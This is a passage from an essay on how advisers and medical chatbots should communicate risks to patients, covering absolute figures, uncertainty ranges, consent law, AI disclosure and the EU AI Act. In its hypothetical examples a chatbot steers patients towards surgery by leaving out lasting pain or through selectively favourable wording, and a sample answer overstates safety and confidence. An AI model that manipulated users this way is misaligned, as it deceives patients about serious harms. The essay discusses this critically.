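According to *Medicines and society* (2025), patients are often less likely to accept a preventive medicine when they see its benefit in absolute terms, but that is a poor reason to go back to relative figures.

Benefits and harms should appear in the same format. The Drug Facts Box, a one-page table developed by Schwartz and Woloshin, puts them side by side. *Navigating the Prescription Drug Information System* reports that in randomised trials, people who received the box understood more and made better-informed choices than those who received standard information. The box for aducanumab, an Alzheimer's drug, lists the rates of brain swelling and bleeding beside the combined results of the two main trials, which showed no meaningful benefit over a placebo for memory, reasoning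 or daily functioning. A patient who saw only the harms might assume that such a dangerous drug must work well.

Presenting risks in the same format also means using the same denominator. People tend to see "1 in 10" as less likely than the same risk expressed with larger numbers, so an adviser who wrote "1 in 10" for one treatment and "10 in 100" for the other would make the first seem less risky, even though the risks are equal.

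The patient also has to know whose risk the figure describes and over what period. If a risk stays at 2% a year, the chance that the event happens within ten years is

1 − 0.98¹⁰ = 18%

so "2%" and "18%" can both be true. Developers of decision aids often leave the period out. *How Inclusive Are Patient Decision Aids for People with Limited Health Literacy?* examined 198 such aids. Most used absolute risks (157) and often named the reference class (143), but only 68 often gave the time frame. Only ten described the same information both positively and negatively, as in "98 survive and 2 die".

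A correct number can still mean little to the person who reads it. According to *Beyond Fracture Probability*, patients with an estimated fracture risk of at least 20% often think of it as low or intermediate, although specialists consider it high. *Communicating Numeric Risk Information to Patients*, a 2025 guide for clinicians, recommends explaining what important numbers mean as well as stating them. Clinicians can do this by comparing the patient's risk with another relevant number, as Ellen Peters and Nadine Jennings describe in a publication summarised in Alzheimer Europe's *Using numerical comparisons to help patients make choices* (2026). The 2025 guide also recommends "teach-back", in which the clinician asks patients to explain the information in their own words. A chatbot could do this after every important answer, without the time pressure of a clinic.

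### The source, the range and the value judgment

A chatbot's "20%" may come from a validated calculator, a published study or a guess, and the patient needs to know which. A warning that the evidence is weak may lower people's trust in a claim. In research cited by Kerr and colleagues, people trusted claims less when the evidence was labelled "low-quality" than when it was labelled "high-quality". People should respond this way, since the label is meant to help them decide how far to rely on the claim.

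Stating uncertainty as a range seems to reduce trust only slightly. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) reports four online experiments with 4,249 people. Participants read a figure such as the number of unemployed people in the UK. Some saw the figure alone, others saw it with a range, and others read that it could be somewhat higher or lower. Across the experiments, the range reduced trust in the figure only slightly (d = 0.15), while the verbal statement reduced it more (d = 0.55). The range had no detectable effect on trust in the people who produced the figure.

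The researchers also ran a trial on the BBC News website, where 1,531 readers answered questions about an article on unemployment. Readers who saw that the rate was "between 3.7% and 4.1%" thought the figure was less certain than did readers who saw only 3.9%, but their trust in it was not detectably lower.

However, people may notice a range without taking in its width. In one of the online experiments, making the range up to four times as wide made no significant difference to how uncertain people thought the figure was. In another, adding the word "estimated" did not convey uncertainty. A patient may therefore need to hear what each end of a range would mean for the decision. These experiments concerned official statistics, and people may pay closer attention to a range when it describes their own chance of dying.

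An adviser should keep forecasts apart from value judgments. "Eight in 100 patients have lasting pain" is a forecast that doctors can check, while "the pain is worth putting up with" is a judgment about how much the pain matters. If an adviser puts both into one recommendation, a patient who accepts the forecast may not realise that they disagree with the judgment.

### A poor answer and a better one

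Suppose a 78-year-old with a narrowed artery asks a chatbot whether to have the operation from the earlier example or take tablets. The chatbot has found the study of 1,000 patients who had each treatment. A poor answer might be:

> The operation is very safe. 98% of patients survive the first month, and it cuts the risk of death by a quarter. Lasting side effects are uncommon. I'm 95% confident it's the right choice for you.

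A better answer would be:

> The study I found doesn't show that people of your age live longer with the operation than with tablets, and the operation has more early risks. Out of every 1,000 patients over 75, about 350 died within five years of the operation and 650 were still alive. With tablets, about 360 died and 640 were still alive. The study had only 200 patients over 75 in each group, so the operation might prevent as many as 100 deaths per 1,000 or cause as many as 80. I have no separate figures for your age for the other risks. Out of 1,000 patients of all ages, 20 died in the first month after the operation and 980 survived. With tablets, 5 died and 995 survived. The early risk of death may be higher at 78. Within five years, 80 had lasting nerve pain after the operation and 10 had it with tablets. Patients and their doctors chose the treatments, so those who had the operation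 may have been fitter to begin with. If you mainly want to avoid an early death or lasting pain, I'd suggest tablets. If you hope the operation will relieve your symptoms, I'd suggest asking the surgeon how often it does that for people of your age, because the study didn't measure it.

| Original wording | Problem | Replacement |
|---|---|---|
| "Very safe" | Decides for the patient how much risk is acceptable | The number of patients who died and survived |
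| "98% survive the first month" | Gives no figure for tablets | 980 out of 1,000 with the operation and 995 with tablets |
| "Cuts the risk of death by a quarter" | Gives no period or starting risk, and is wrong for patients over 75, whose risk fell by about 3% | 350 and 360 deaths out of 1,000 over five years, with a range for the difference |
| "Lasting side effects are uncommon" | Suggests a risk well below the true 8% to anyone who knows the official definition | 80 and 10 out of 1,000 |
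| "95% confident that it's the right choice" | Makes a value judgment look like a forecast | A suggestion that depends on what the patient wants |
| No source | The patient cannot tell a study from a guess | The study's size and its main weakness |

The better answer starts with the main conclusion because patients tend to remember the gist longer than the numbers. It also includes some figures that cover patients of all ages. Leaving them out would have hidden the lasting pain, and presenting them as figures for a 78-year-old would have been false.

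The better answer's drawback is that it is several times as long as the poor one. Kerr and colleagues had the same problem with their vaccine texts, as the balanced one had 542 words and the persuasive one had 289. A chatbot could give the first paragraph and the main comparison, then offer the rest. But it should not leave the mention of lasting pain for a later screen that many patients would never open.

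### Patients who would rather not see a number

In *Strategic Patient Involvement in Medical AI Co-Design*, Arbelaez Ossa, Boonstra and colleagues (2026) asked 11 people with heart failure to design an AI tool for predicting cardiovascular risk. Such a tool could help decide whether a patient can safely go home from the emergency department. The participants completed an online course and a webinar, then worked in two groups during a two-day workshop. Both groups wanted a tool for patients as well as doctors that would describe the risk in plain words with clear next steps instead of a number, give no prediction when it could not make a reliable one, and let patients choose how much they learned.

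This seems to conflict with the evidence that numbers improve understanding. Eleven people cannot represent all patients, and the groups' agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because all the participants prepared the same way and attended the same workshop. In *Exploring the MAPPING application to facilitate risk communication and shared decision-making*, by contrast, patients with gynaecological cancer generally preferred numbers, while most of their doctors used words or drawings.

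Still, the heart patients had a good point, because someone waiting in an emergency department has to decide whether to go home, and "a 6% risk of death" is not a recommendation. A tool could recommend the next step first and give the number to anyone who asks. The number has to remain available because the recommendation depends on a risk threshold that the patient may not share. If the tool advises everyone with a risk above 5% to stay, a patient with a 6% risk who dreads hospitals and would accept 8% cannot learn from "high risk, please stay" that their own threshold would favor going home.

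Unreliable predictions can do harm, but a rule that withheld every prediction with a wide range would also hide some useful ones. If a patient's decision changes at a risk of 20%, a range of 25–60% settles it because the whole range is above 20%, while the narrower range of 15–25% does not. Withholding a prediction can also mislead patients, who may assume there is no danger if they see no warning. When a tool has no reliable estimate, it should display that fact to the patient and explain the reason.

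The heart patients' wish to choose how much they learned is a form of the right not to know. *Montgomery* allows patients to decline information about risks, but the choice has to be theirs. Family doctors interviewed for *Clinical decision making and risk appraisal using electronic risk assessment tools* disagreed about whether to tell patients a computer's estimate of their cancer risk. Some felt patients had a right to it, and one said, "it's their risk". More thought numbers were not appropriate for patients, because patients might misunderstand them or become anxious. A doctor who withholds the estimate for either reason is deciding for the patient, as the doctors did in *Canterbury* and *Montgomery*.

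*Diagnostic Communication and the Care That Follows*, a 2026 review, argues that doctors have a duty to tell patients about uncertainty, whether or not it makes them feel better, because patients are entitled to make an informed choice. Research can help doctors find a kinder or clearer way to tell them.

An adviser has to ask whether a patient wants the figures before giving them, but the question itself reveals something. A patient who hears "Would you like to know your chance of surviving this?" has learned that survival is in doubt. It would be better to ask before any result exists, and in general terms, such as whether the patient likes to see all the numbers or only wants to know what to do next. The patient should be able to change their mind at any time. Someone who declines the percentages must still know what the operation involves and that it could kill or disable them, since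 otherwise their consent is barely informed.

### Whether an adviser should recommend a treatment

Patients often ask what the adviser would do, and some will struggle to combine several risks and benefits without help, yet the first of Blastland and co-authors' rules seems to forbid recommendations. Refusing to answer may not be neutral either, because a patient can guess at a recommendation from the adviser's wording, and an open recommendation is at least easier to question.

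People may follow a chatbot's recommendation too readily. In Krügel and colleagues' footbridge experiment, ChatGPT's advice influenced people just as much without reasons as with them. A chatbot should therefore give the facts first, ask what matters to the patient, and only then make a recommendation, explaining which of the patient's aims it serves. If the chatbot says "If you mainly want to avoid lasting pain, I'd suggest tablets", a patient with a different aim can reject the advice without disputing the facts. The chatbot should also disclose any conflict of interest, such as a hospital's income from operations.

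It is uncertain how well a balanced text with an open recommendation would work. Kerr and colleagues treated informing and persuading as alternatives and did not test the combination, but they suggest it for future research. Patients might skip the figures and go straight to the recommendation, in which case the balanced information would do little more than make the advice look fair.

### Telling patients what the AI system did

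Patients who ask a chatbot for advice know that it is an AI system, but they may not know when their doctor has relied on one. *Algorithmic Medicine and the Duty to Disclose* (Rodriguez, 2026, *Michigan Law Review*) describes a patient who hears from a trusted doctor that a scan shows no tumour and discovers weeks later that an algorithm had ruled out the cancer. Rodriguez argues that the use of an algorithm's judgment is itself a material fact under *Canterbury*, because a reasonable patient would want to know who or what made the judgment. Courts already treat the decision-maker's identity as relevant when a different surgeon operates, a trainee takes part or a hospital outsources the reading of a scan.

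Rodriguez proposes that doctors should have to acknowledge an AI system once it plays a meaningful part in a diagnosis or treatment decision. They would not have to explain how it works, let the patient veto it or offer care without it.

There are several reasons to hesitate before routinely telling patients that AI was used in their care. Most American hospitals already use predictive AI, so a notice could end up on every form and few patients would read it. It is also hard to decide which uses to disclose. A program that moves a scan to the top of the radiologist's list may affect the result as much as one that marks a suspected tumour. Under *Canterbury*, a patient who sues must show that a reasonable person would have refused the treatment if the doctor had disclosed the risk. Few patients would refuse cancer surgery only because software had helped to read the scan.

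These objections are stronger against a standard notice than against Rodriguez's principle, which concerns who has authority over a patient's care. Patients may have a legitimate interest in that even when disclosure would not change their decision. A useful disclosure would also say what the system did, whether a doctor checked the result independently, and how accurate it has been for similar patients. "A program estimated your risk at 12%, and your surgeon thinks that is too low because of your lungs" gives the patient more to ask about than "We use AI in your care." Hospitals have not settled whether to disclose AI use. *Should hospitals tell patients when AI is involved in their care?* (Bruce, 2026) presents a debate between a hospital group's chief health information officer, the head of a health company and a cardiologist at a US government research agency.

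### The EU's ban on manipulation and developers' own rules

The EU's AI Act has banned some manipulation by AI systems since February 2025, according to the European Commission's *AI Act* page. EUbusiness' *EU starts to enforce AI Act rules and transparency requirements* (2026) reports that the Commission and national authorities began enforcing the Act's rules on 2 August 2026. An amending law that came into force a few days earlier postponed the obligations for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, but it left the ban on manipulation in place, according to the independent guide *Digital Omnibus on AI*.

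The ban is narrower than most philosophical accounts of manipulation. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* points out that it applies only when all its conditions are met. The AI system must use techniques that are subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive. These must aim to distort people's behaviour, or have that effect, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. They must also cause, or be reasonably likely to cause, significant harm, for example to someone's health or finances. The *EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Established by the AI Act* call for a narrow reading because the fines are the highest in the Act, at up to €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

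The ban could apply to a company whose chatbot was trained to increase the number of operations and left out the lasting pain, because the answer would mislead patients about a serious harm. The law firm Freshfields describes deceptive techniques as presenting false or misleading information with the aim or effect of deceiving people, so the ban might still apply if the company showed that nobody planned the omission. In the guidelines, the Commission also expects the provider of a general-purpose chatbot to build in safeguards against manipulation before release.

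Saying "98% survive" is much less likely to break the law. The figure is true, the patient can work out the other 2%, and a regulator would have to show that the wording appreciably impaired the patient's decision and was likely to cause significant harm. A chatbot could shift thousands of close decisions with this wording without doing provable harm to any one patient. The Act therefore guards against the worst cases but doesn't set a standard for good advice.

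Anthropic and OpenAI both publish rules for how their models should communicate confidence. *Claude's new constitution* announced a document describing how Anthropic wants its model Claude to behave, including high standards of honesty and careful reasoning under moral uncertainty. In the January 2026 version, Anthropic asks Claude to convey neither more nor less confidence than it has, and to influence people only by legitimate means such as evidence and sound arguments. In the 2025 versions of a similar document, the Model Spec, OpenAI tells its models to convey their confidence accurately, particularly when a mistake could do serious harm, and not to pursue an agenda of their own by concealing relevant facts or emphasising them selectively.

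OpenAI also tells its models to express uncertainty in ordinary language by default and to avoid percentages unless the user asks for them or they would be normal in the conversation. That rule covers the model's stated confidence, so a chatbot can still tell a patient facing surgery that 8% of people have lasting pain afterward. But people interpret words such as "possible" so differently that the patient may need numbers for both the risk and the model's confidence. Both companies' rules describe intended behavior, and finding out how the models actually behave requires testing.

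### Testing whether advice informs people

A developer could test a medical chatbot by giving volunteers a realistic decision, such as choosing between the operation and tablets, and randomly assigning them to use the chatbot or read a standard leaflet.

One test is whether users make the same choices when given equivalent descriptions. The chatbot would give survival figures to half of its users and mortality figures to the other half, with everything else unchanged. The developer should also vary the wording of users' questions, since the chatbot might echo "survival" or "death". A small study can easily miss a real effect, so a difference that is not statistically significant would not prove that choices are stable. If about half of the users choose the operation and the wording makes no difference, the developer would need about 1,700 people in each group for an 80% chance of establishing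 that any difference is below five percentage points.

A chatbot that persuaded every user to have the operation would get a perfect score on this test, so the developer also has to measure how well users understand the risks. Before and after the conversation, users would estimate the chances of early death, death within five years and lasting pain under each treatment. An independent expert should choose the questions and take the correct answers from the evidence. If the questions covered only facts that the chatbot had mentioned, a chatbot that left out lasting pain could still get a perfect score.

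The remaining test is whether users' choices move towards what they value. Before the conversation, users would say how they weigh a longer life against early risk and lasting pain. The developer could then work out which treatment fits each person's answers. In this invented example, the operation fits the answers of 100 users, and tablets fit those of another 100.

| | Chose the operation, of 100 it suits | Chose tablets, of 100 they suit | Total choosing the operation | Choices that fit the user's values |
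|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaflet | 60 | 60 | 100 | 60% |
| Informative chatbot | 85 | 85 | 100 | 85% |
| Steering chatbot | 95 | 30 | 165 | 62.5% |

The informative chatbot helps 50 more people make a choice that suits them, without changing the number of operations. The steering chatbot also improves the average slightly, so a developer could present it as a success by reporting only the last column. But it halves the number of suitable choices among people who would be better off with tablets. The developer should therefore report the results separately for people whose values favour each treatment.

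Someone who has never thought about living with constant pain may give a careless answer about their values before talking to the chatbot and a better one afterward. A test that treated the first answer as final would score the change as a failure. The developer could ask users about their values again a few weeks later, without the chatbot, and have them explain any change. If the change lasts and the user can explain it with accurate facts about both treatments, it is more likely to have come from learning than from pressure.
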